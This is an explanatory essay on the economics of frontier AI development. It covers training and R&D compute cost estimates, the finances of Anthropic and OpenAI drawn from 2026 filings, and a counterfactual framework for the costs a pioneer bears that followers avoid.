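# Paying for frontier AI development: the economics of being first and the costs a pioneer bears

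## What a frontier AI model costs to develop

A company that wants to build a leading AI model has to pay to find out what works. It tries many designs, training methods and sources of data, discards most of them, and builds its product from the rest. Competitors can then learn something from the product, and from the papers and rumours around it, without having paid for the search. Economists call it a spillover when other firms get part of the benefit of one firm's spending for free. Most industries that do research have spillovers. In AI the search costs billions of dollars, so it matters a good deal who pays for it.

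A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A pioneer is the developer that first reaches a particular capability or opens a particular market, and a follower is a developer that gets there later. A firm can be a pioneer in one area and a follower in another.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets the weights. A program runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Both consist of arithmetic done by specialised chips in data centres, and the industry calls this input compute.

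Training is a fixed cost, since it is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. It is also mostly a sunk cost, because the developer cannot get the money back if the model fails in the market. Inference is a marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, because each further answer takes chip time and electricity. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. A developer therefore has to charge more than the cost of inference to recover what it spent on development. Let C be the pioneer's development cost, and let k be the fraction of C that a follower must spend to match the pioneer. If k is close to 1, going first carries little penalty. If k is 0.1, the follower has a tenth as much to recover and can charge less.

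### From the first experiment to release

Developers start work on a new generation of models by training many small ones, which lets them compare ideas cheaply. They then repeat the promising experiments at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. These larger trials, often called derisking runs, can expose faults before they spoil a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

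Data also costs money. Developers collect and filter text, images and code, pay for licences, and hire people to write and grade examples. They also use existing models to generate synthetic training data, which takes more compute. Companies pay to train some models that never reach customers, either because the models perform worse than expected or because better ones replace them.

The final training run produces the released model. It begins with pre-training, in which the model is trained to predict huge amounts of text or other data. Post-training then makes the model useful, through supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, which keeps the chips less busy.

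Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and may have to train it further or add safeguards. The cost of this work is hard to estimate. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public cost estimates for models released up to 2023, but it includes evaluation in development compute without pricing it separately.

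"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates staff costs for four models (OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra). It takes the contributors listed on each model's paper, estimates what share of a working year each person gave, and multiplies by typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year including overheads and company shares. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. The estimates of working time are rough, and the 49 percent figure is for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. A cost estimate that covers only chips therefore leaves out roughly a third or more of the total.

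More recent figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, break down the company-wide expenses of three developers: Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. In these figures, R&D compute means all the computing used to develop models, from small experiments to final training runs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
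|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4,100M (42%) | $142M (45%) | $183M (59%) |
| Inference compute | $2,700M (28%) | $38M (12%) | $9M (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900M (30%), including other costs | $48M (15%) | $72M (23%) |
| Other | included above | $86M (27%) | $48M (15%) |
| Total expenses | $9,700M | $314M | $312M |

The Chinese figures come from documents that both firms had to publish for their IPOs in January 2026. Anthropic's are less reliable because they come from press reports of its own projections near the end of the year. At all three companies, R&D compute is the largest expense that Epoch AI could separate out, and it exceeds the cost of serving customers.

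### Why published training costs disagree

Estimates of what it cost to train the same model can differ by a factor of twenty even when no one has made a mistake, mainly because there are different ways for a developer to get chips and for an analyst to assign the cost of those chips to a model.

A developer that rents chips pays a cloud company for each hour it uses each one. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, while Google and Meta mostly own their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Owning takes far more money at the start. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical data centre drawing one gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. But an owner still has the chips when a training run ends and can use them to train the next model or run inference, or rent them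 out, so the whole purchase shouldn't be charged to one model.

Accountants deal with this by amortising, or spreading an asset's price over its useful life. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value at the rate newer chips improve on it, so after one year it is worth about 72 percent of its price. They then count the value the chips lose during a training run as a cost of that run. New chips lose about 8 percent of their purchase price over a 90-day run. The amortised figure is therefore far below the purchase price, as in their estimates for GPT-4 (released in March 2023).

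| What the figure counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Chips' loss of value and energy, final training run only | $40M |
| The same run at cloud rental prices | about twice the amortised figure, on average across models |
| Chips' loss of value over the whole development, experiments included | $90M |
| Buying all the hardware used for the final run | $800M |

None of these figures includes staff costs. If hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total, as it did for the four models studied, then GPT-4 cost roughly $140 million to $190 million to develop. This estimate still excludes data purchases, data-centre buildings and interest on any loans.

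The $800 million is the better measure of how much money a newcomer has to find if it can't rent chips. The amortised or rental cost of the whole development, plus staff and data, is much closer to C, the cost that a developer must recover from sales and that a follower might avoid. The amortised figure assumes that the owner keeps the chips busy afterwards. If demand for AI collapsed and the chips stood idle, much more of the $800 million would be sunk.

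### Turning operations into dollars

Developers seldom publish what they paid, so analysts usually work from the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The conversion is:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 1 because chips wait for data, memory and each other. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

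A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $222 million at $2 per chip-hour. This assumes chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. At 25 percent utilisation, each chip completes 2.5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 9 × 10^17 per hour, so the run needs 111 million chip-hours. A cluster of 50,000 chips would finish it in 93 days.

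The estimate is sensitive to inputs that outsiders have to guess. The same run costs about $120 million with 35 percent utilisation and a price of $1.50, but about $560 million with 15 percent and $3. All of these values are within the ranges that Epoch AI's researchers treat as plausible.

An analyst who knows more about the cluster than about the number of operations can skip the first half of the formula. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, using satellite images and other evidence about a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and multiplying the high ends gives nearly $1.2 billion, with a middle value around $400 million.

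OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the largest published estimate of training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database. By the method in the worked example, that much compute would cost roughly $2 billion. This figure is probably too high because it assumes H100-class chips, and newer chips do more work per dollar, though a large share of reinforcement learning would raise the cost. The estimate is still good enough to put the final training run of a current frontier model at around a billion dollars or more.

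### How much of the spending goes on the final run

People quote the cost of the final training run because it's the part of development that outsiders can estimate. A follower that already knew what works would still have to pay for that run, so it would save little if the run were most of the cost. It could in principle save a lot if most of the money goes on finding the right recipe.

The best evidence on how developers split R&D compute spending between final training runs and other work comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, March 2026), which compares OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. For each company, Denain and Wu divided the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models by its total R&D compute spending over a matching period.

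| | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for the Chinese firms come from their share-sale documents. Because a company pays for a model's development some months before its release, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released one quarter later. They took the number of operations for each model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the developer had disclosed too little. They then applied the formula above, using the speed of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 percent in pre-training and fine-tuning, and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. To measure how much uncertainty in the inputs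 affects the result, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculated the total 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

OpenAI's total is based on documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024 and that reporters later saw, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. A three-year schedule would make the total $6 billion and the share about 8 percent.

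The Chinese shares could move by more than that. The estimated training cost of Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent, although that calculation removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves its experiments in the denominator. The $141 million is also supposed to cover four quarters, yet Epoch AI's table of company expenses assigns $142 million to the first three quarters of 2025. If the table is right, a full year's spending was higher and MiniMax's share was lower than 22.6 percent. Z.ai's total covers only computing services it bought from others, so including its own hardware would lower its share too. The article also gives two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent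 in the appendix, and the lower range would raise the shares by making final runs more expensive.

None of these corrections looks large enough to raise the final run's share of development compute above half, so the basic finding seems solid. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took, in total, between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. The newer shares imply higher multiples, of about 10 for OpenAI, 8 for Z.ai and 4.4 for MiniMax.

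These multiples are not quite comparable with the old one. The earlier estimate covered one model at a time, whereas a company's R&D compute for a year includes early work on models it will release much later and basic research that may never lead to a model. If the company's budget is growing quickly, this work will be large compared with the final training runs of the current generation. The new shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, during which the company pays for chips that do little.

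Denain and Wu then asked whether the shares show anything about catching up. A follower can read what the leaders publish, study how their models behave, train on their outputs (distillation), or just benefit from knowing that something is possible. It should then need fewer experiments, so final runs should make up more of its R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude on a large scale. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because it rests on three companies and the error bars are wide.

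That seems right, and data from more companies might not settle it, because the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs is a weak test of what a follower saves. If a follower learned enough from the leader to halve the compute for both its experiments and its final model, its bill would fall by half but that share would stay the same. Nor does dividing one company's budget by another's give k. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on R&D compute and 35 times as much as MiniMax, but it also made more capable models. The OpenAI figure does suggest a rough floor, since a follower that could skip everything except final runs as expensive as OpenAI's would spend about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget. Neither Chinese firm came close to skipping everything else, as they put between 77 and 88 percent of their own R&D compute into work other than final runs.

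### How fast the cost is growing

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs calculated from cloud prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. The rate rose to about 3 when they left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate because Google does not sell them. Extending the main trend, they expected the amortised cost of a training run to reach a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

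Later estimates are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, estimated that training costs for the largest models were growing 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) has training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. The choice of models and the way of pricing chips affect the rate, as the exercise with Google's chips showed, so the three numbers are not good evidence of a steady acceleration.

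The newest figure is consistent with its components. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. Better chips offset some of the growth in compute and developers pay for the rest, which implies that costs grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

Training compute has grown partly because developers run their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This can't continue much further, because beyond about nine months a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, and developers will then have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute. The price of compute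 can also rise. Chip-hours became about 30 percent more expensive in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The evidence for all these trends is thinner for the leading models than the growth rates suggest. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models, as Our World in Data points out.

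The cost of a final training run can fall while the cost of development rises, so looking only at final runs can make frontier models seem to be getting cheaper when they aren't. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 did. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

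Most public figures for 2026 combine development and inference costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You (2026) in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. He estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Some of Anthropic's spending went to serving customers, so the total is only an upper limit on what it spent on computing for new models. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that the public should be able to see how developers allocate their compute, and has released a snapshot of its own allocation.

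## How the money is raised and recovered

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion, twelve times its revenue a year earlier, and still made an operating loss. AI executives often argue that losses like this are misleading, because each model pays for itself and the loss comes from building the next one. Whether a model earns back its development cost is a separate question from whether the company makes money in a given year.

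### Profitable models and unprofitable years

Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model. Over the next year, the model brings in $2 billion after inference costs, for a profit of $1 billion. That same year, the company spends $5 billion developing a successor. Its accounts for the year therefore show a loss of $3 billion, even though its only finished model was profitable.

The profit on the model depends heavily on its selling life, T, the number of months from its release until that generation of models is obsolete. A model that earns $2 billion in twelve months earns about $167 million a month. At that rate, if T is six months, the model brings in $1 billion and only breaks even, and the company's loss for the year grows to $4 billion.

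Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a similar example in an August 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, and suggested treating each model as a separate company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters the same month that his company would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training. Altman's claim is weaker because it implies only that customers pay more than it costs to serve them, which could be true for years without the company ever recovering C, the cost of development.

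Amodei's version depends on which research counts as part of a model's cost. OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024. If the $1 billion in the example paid for the final run alone, and the whole research budget was ten times larger, $2 billion of earnings would repay the run twice over but cover only a fifth of the budget. Charging the entire budget to one model would overstate its cost, since some of the research goes into later models. Nobody has a correct way to divide the cost of an experiment that failed, or one that helped three models. It's safer to pool the models and ask whether a company's sales this year repay everything it spent on development last year.

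The other thing to test is what happens when spending stops growing. Let r be the number of dollars a model earns, after inference costs, for each dollar of its development cost. Let g be the factor by which development cost grows from one model to the next. With one new model a year, and ignoring other costs:

result for the year = (r − g) × development cost of the model now on sale

In the example, r is 2 and g is 5. If g dropped to 1 and r stayed at 2, the company would make a dollar of profit for every dollar it spent on development. This is why executives can describe the losses as a choice. But r probably wouldn't stay at 2, because a company that held its spending flat while its rivals increased theirs would soon be selling an inferior model. If all the developers held their spending flat, each model might sell for longer, but followers would also have time to catch up and undercut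 its price. The formula doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Rising costs also concentrate the risk in the latest model. When each model costs five times as much as the last, a company might spend $1 billion, $5 billion and $25 billion on three successive models. If the first two bring in twice what they cost and the third brings in nothing, the company gains $6 billion and then loses $25 billion. A record of profitable models is therefore weak evidence that investors will make a profit overall.

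### What falling prices do to a model's selling life

Competition keeps r down because customers can soon buy the same capability for much less. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given score on a test falls 13-fold a year. Their article summarises Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a longer Epoch AI report that tracks the lowest price of reaching each score on five benchmarks over about three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

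Prices fell more slowly on the games (7- to 10-fold a year) than on mathematics (16- to 19-fold). They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66 percent a quarter, compared with 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge more for a new capability before competition and better technology remove that premium.

At the initial rate, work that costs $100 when a capability first appears costs $34 three months later and about $12 after six months. A developer that had to match those prices, and sold the same amount of work each quarter, would collect two-thirds of its first year's revenue in the first three months. Its serving costs would also fall, so its profit might fall more slowly than its revenue, but most of the premium would still be gone well before the end of the year.

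The rate of decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year, and the earlier estimates it cites range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to the cost of real work, which may require repeated attempts and a person to check the result. Investors may also be paying for part of the decline. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that a developer that sells at a loss makes the technology look cheaper than it is.

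These figures describe a fixed capability, but most customers move to newer models and use them more. The Swiss business school IMD (2026) gives an example in which the price of a unit of AI work drops from a dollar to ten cents while the job grows from one unit to fifty, so the customer's bill rises from $1 to $5. Something similar seems to be happening at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was about 5 percent of second-quarter revenue, and total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. But falling prices do mean that the company has to keep paying for new models to hold on to its revenue.

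### What Anthropic's filings show

Anthropic published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results on November 2. The quarterly figures are unaudited, but they are much better evidence than leaks and projections.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
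| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $14.4 billion | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

The revenue and operating results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the third-quarter computing expense comes from Sacra, an investment research firm. The figures in the first column are the half-year and nine-month totals minus the later quarters.

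The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, which includes developing new models. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

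Revenue per dollar of computing shows the trend better. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. The figure then fell to $1.72. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) describes the same decline as a drop in "compute gross margin" from 52 to 42 percent. An ordinary gross margin would be higher because it excludes computing used for research.

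The net losses are far larger, mostly because of accounting charges. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to hand over, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. These charges and similar ones made up $21.9 billion of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss, according to Sacra. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) mistakenly attributes that net loss largely to computing costs. For 2025, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports a loss of $42 billion, including an accounting charge of $34 billion. The charges do reflect a real loss to existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company, but they don't show whether customers pay enough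 to cover the cost of models.

The filings allow a rough test of whether the models pay for themselves. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion as the computing cost of research and development in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total computing expense for those six months was only about $8.9 billion, so the $9.7 billion probably covers all research and development, including staff. If so, the company would have made about $9 billion in that period before paying for any new research.

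Development in 2025 cost less than that, or at worst slightly more. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 expenses leaves at most $7 billion for development after subtracting inference. Those figures implied a loss of $5.2 billion for the year, but Deutscher (2026) found a larger loss in the draft prospectus, reported in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*. If the whole difference went to development, the total would be about $9.8 billion, which Anthropic would have earned back in six or seven months at its early 2026 rate.

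This calculation supports Amodei's argument, at least for one company and one year, and it includes the cost of failed experiments. But it favors his argument by counting revenue from models that Anthropic finished in 2026 while ignoring what the company spent on them that year. Demand also grew extraordinarily fast during this period, and models released in a slower year might take much longer to repay their cost.

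Anthropic has needed surprisingly little of its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, partly because expenses such as paying staff in shares reduce profit without using cash.

### Fixed commitments and customers who can leave

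Anthropic has committed to spend much more than it has spent so far. By the November filing, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $448 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year on average. Google's cloud business alone accounts for $121.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

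Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under these contracts in the twelve months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, so if revenue stopped growing, these payments alone would exceed it. The company held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover the first year's payments twice over, but not the average of $105 billion a year for long.

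Anthropic can get out of some of these contracts. About $213.8 billion of the total comes from agreements that give a party the right to terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money or the buildings. Tully looked at seven contracts from the October filing, worth $630 billion, and found that 70 percent of that value was non-cancellable, which means Anthropic has to pay for that capacity whether it uses it or not.

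Anthropic's customers have promised far less than the company itself has. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June. The company has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would narrow the gap.

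So far the flexibility has worked in Anthropic's favour. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, meaning that a group of customers was spending about nine times as much as it had a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. But the same flexibility lets customers cut their spending, and they would have good reason to if a rival offered a better or cheaper model.

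These commitments also weaken the argument that a developer can become profitable by no longer increasing its spending. The formula assumes the company chooses g each year, but Anthropic has already fixed much of its computing bill for the rest of the decade. It could move computing from research to serving customers, which would help if customers wanted it, but if demand fell it would still owe the money. However, the contracts replace the expensive short-term computing behind the third-quarter loss, and a developer that ordered too little would have to turn customers away.

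### OpenAI, and developers with a rich parent

The best annual figures for OpenAI come from its audited 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists the main results as revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Most of the $60.4 billion net loss therefore arose outside OpenAI's operations, as was also the case at Anthropic.

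OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025. Anthropic spent around $2.80, based on revenue of about $4.5 billion and an operating loss of $8 billion. Their spending relative to revenue diverged in 2026. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which relays a report in The Information, OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion and its operating loss was 122 percent of that, so it spent $2.22 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about $1.35. OpenAI's quarterly figures are unaudited and may use different definitions, but the gap is probably too wide to be only an accounting difference.

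*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. The company had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing during 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Unless revenue for the year is well above the August rate, computing alone will cost OpenAI more than it takes in. Investors were willing to cover the difference. In March, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026).

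Google and Meta can pay for models out of their advertising businesses, so they don't have to persuade investors that the models are worth funding on their own. A model can justify its cost by improving search or advertising, or by attracting customers to a cloud service, even if it brings in little revenue directly. This makes it very hard for outsiders to calculate whether Google's Gemini models have repaid their cost. Epoch AI can only estimate that Google's AI laboratory uses the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, because Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

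An AI developer with a rich parent company still needs outside money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and internet companies will spend $770 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2026, and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Google, which Alphabet owns, had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

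### Who loses if the money doesn't come back

Shareholders take the first loss, because a company owes them nothing if a model fails. Anthropic's shareholders were at first private investors. In May 2026 they put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, in a round led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The public offering lets anyone with a brokerage account share the risk. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the company and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, a total of about $58 billion to $64 billion.

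These new shareholders have little control over how the company spends their money. According to Anthropic's filing, the founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. Holders of the convertible notes started with more protection, because lenders have a right to be repaid before shareholders. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already, which would leave their holders with the same risk as other shareholders.

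Cloud and chip suppliers take on risk when they build data centres for a developer, because even a non-cancellable contract protects them only for as long as the developer can pay. Some suppliers are more exposed because they also own shares in the developer. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing, so if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both an investment and one of its biggest customers. About half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which is also a major shareholder. Other contracts can be cancelled. SpaceX, the rocket company that now also develops AI, rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the investment blog inter.capital. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another customer for that computing.

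Customers who pay by use risk the least, although they might have to rebuild their software around another company's model if their supplier failed. Those who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments accept more of the risk in return for lower prices. They could be left paying for a model that is no longer the best available, or whose equivalent a competitor sells for a tenth of the price.

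Loans to cloud companies and data-centre builders finance much of the construction. A data centre is reasonable security for a loan while demand for computing is strong, but it would lose value just when a developer couldn't pay its bills. In August 2026 Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Anthropic's commitments have grown considerably since then, and nearly a quarter of them now come from contracts that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions such as a supplier raising the money.

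## Costs that a pioneer pays and followers avoid

A large development bill doesn't show that going first is expensive, because a company that copies Anthropic's products also needs chips, electricity and engineers, perhaps in nearly the same amounts. To measure what the pioneer loses by being early, we have to estimate what its competitors would have paid if it had never started.

### A test for pioneer costs

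A pioneer cost is a cost that followers avoid, wholly or partly, because the pioneer has already paid it. The test is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise:

follower's saving = its bill if the pioneer had never paid − its actual bill

Followers also have to pay to serve customers. A competitor would have paid just as much to answer its own users' questions if Anthropic had answered none. Most spending on electricity and data centres is high for followers too.

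Followers do not usually avoid the costs of bad luck. A faulty batch of chips can ruin a training run, and a follower runs the same risk with its own chips. The pioneer's loss saves the follower money only if the follower learns from it how to prevent the fault.

Some costs fall on followers instead. A follower may have to offer discounts to win customers who already use the pioneer's product, or outbid the pioneer for scarce researchers. These costs don't reduce what the pioneer spends, but following is cheaper only if the follower's savings exceed them.

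Economists and management scholars use a wider term, first-mover disadvantage, for anything that leaves an early entrant worse off than a late one. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, listed four sources: followers can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, they enter after technical and market uncertainty has fallen, new technologies give entrants other ways into the market, and established firms are slow to adapt. Free-riding passes the counterfactual test. Lower uncertainty passes only if the pioneer's attempt settled a question that time would not have settled anyway. The other two fail, because a new technology can arrive whether or not anyone pioneered the old one, and a pioneer's slowness to adapt is due to its own management.

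For development costs, the test gives a way to build up k, the follower's bill as a fraction of the pioneer's bill C. Split C into items c₁, c₂ and so on, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the share of each that the follower still has to pay:

k = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) ÷ C

Suppose a pioneer's development cost, C, is $1 billion, with $100 million for final training runs, $300 million for experiments that worked and $600 million for experiments that failed. A follower that pays for all of the final runs, 60 percent of the successful experiments and 30 percent of the failures spends $460 million, so k, its spending as a fraction of C, is 0.46. If it has to repeat half of the failures, k rises to 0.58. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a follower's spending can depend on whether it can skip the failures. C excludes lawsuits and customer education, so k can miss part of what a follower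 saves.

### Research, chips and customers

| Cost | What a follower may skip | What it still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Failed research | Dead ends it can recognise | Failures it can't see coming |
| Chips bought early | Very little | Its own chips, at later prices |
| Teaching customers | Explaining what the product is for | Winning its own customers |
| First lawsuits and inquiries | Arguing questions already settled | Its own conduct |
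| First safety tests | Inventing the method | Testing its own models |
| Serving customers | Nothing | All of it |

A follower that can work out which design succeeded can skip the failed alternatives without ever learning that the pioneer tried them. If the finished model reveals little about how the developer built it, the follower may have to repeat many of the failed experiments. The saving also depends on what the follower would have tried on its own, since the pioneer's spending on a failed approach saves nothing for a follower that would never have tried it.

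The expense of buying chips early is harder to classify as a cost of going first. Suppose a pioneer spends $1 billion on chips and a follower buys the same computing power a year later. At the recent rate of improvement in chips, the follower pays about $670 million. It saves $330 million by waiting, and would have done so even if the pioneer had bought nothing. Only whatever the pioneer's orders contributed to the chip maker's research on the next generation might count as a cost of going first. Waiting doesn't always save money, since the price of computing can rise, as it did in early 2026. The pioneer also gets a year's use of its chips before the follower buys any.

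Economists call the benefit later entrants get from newer equipment a vintage effect. It can hurt pioneers badly, even though it isn't a pioneer cost. In *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002) compared 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology.

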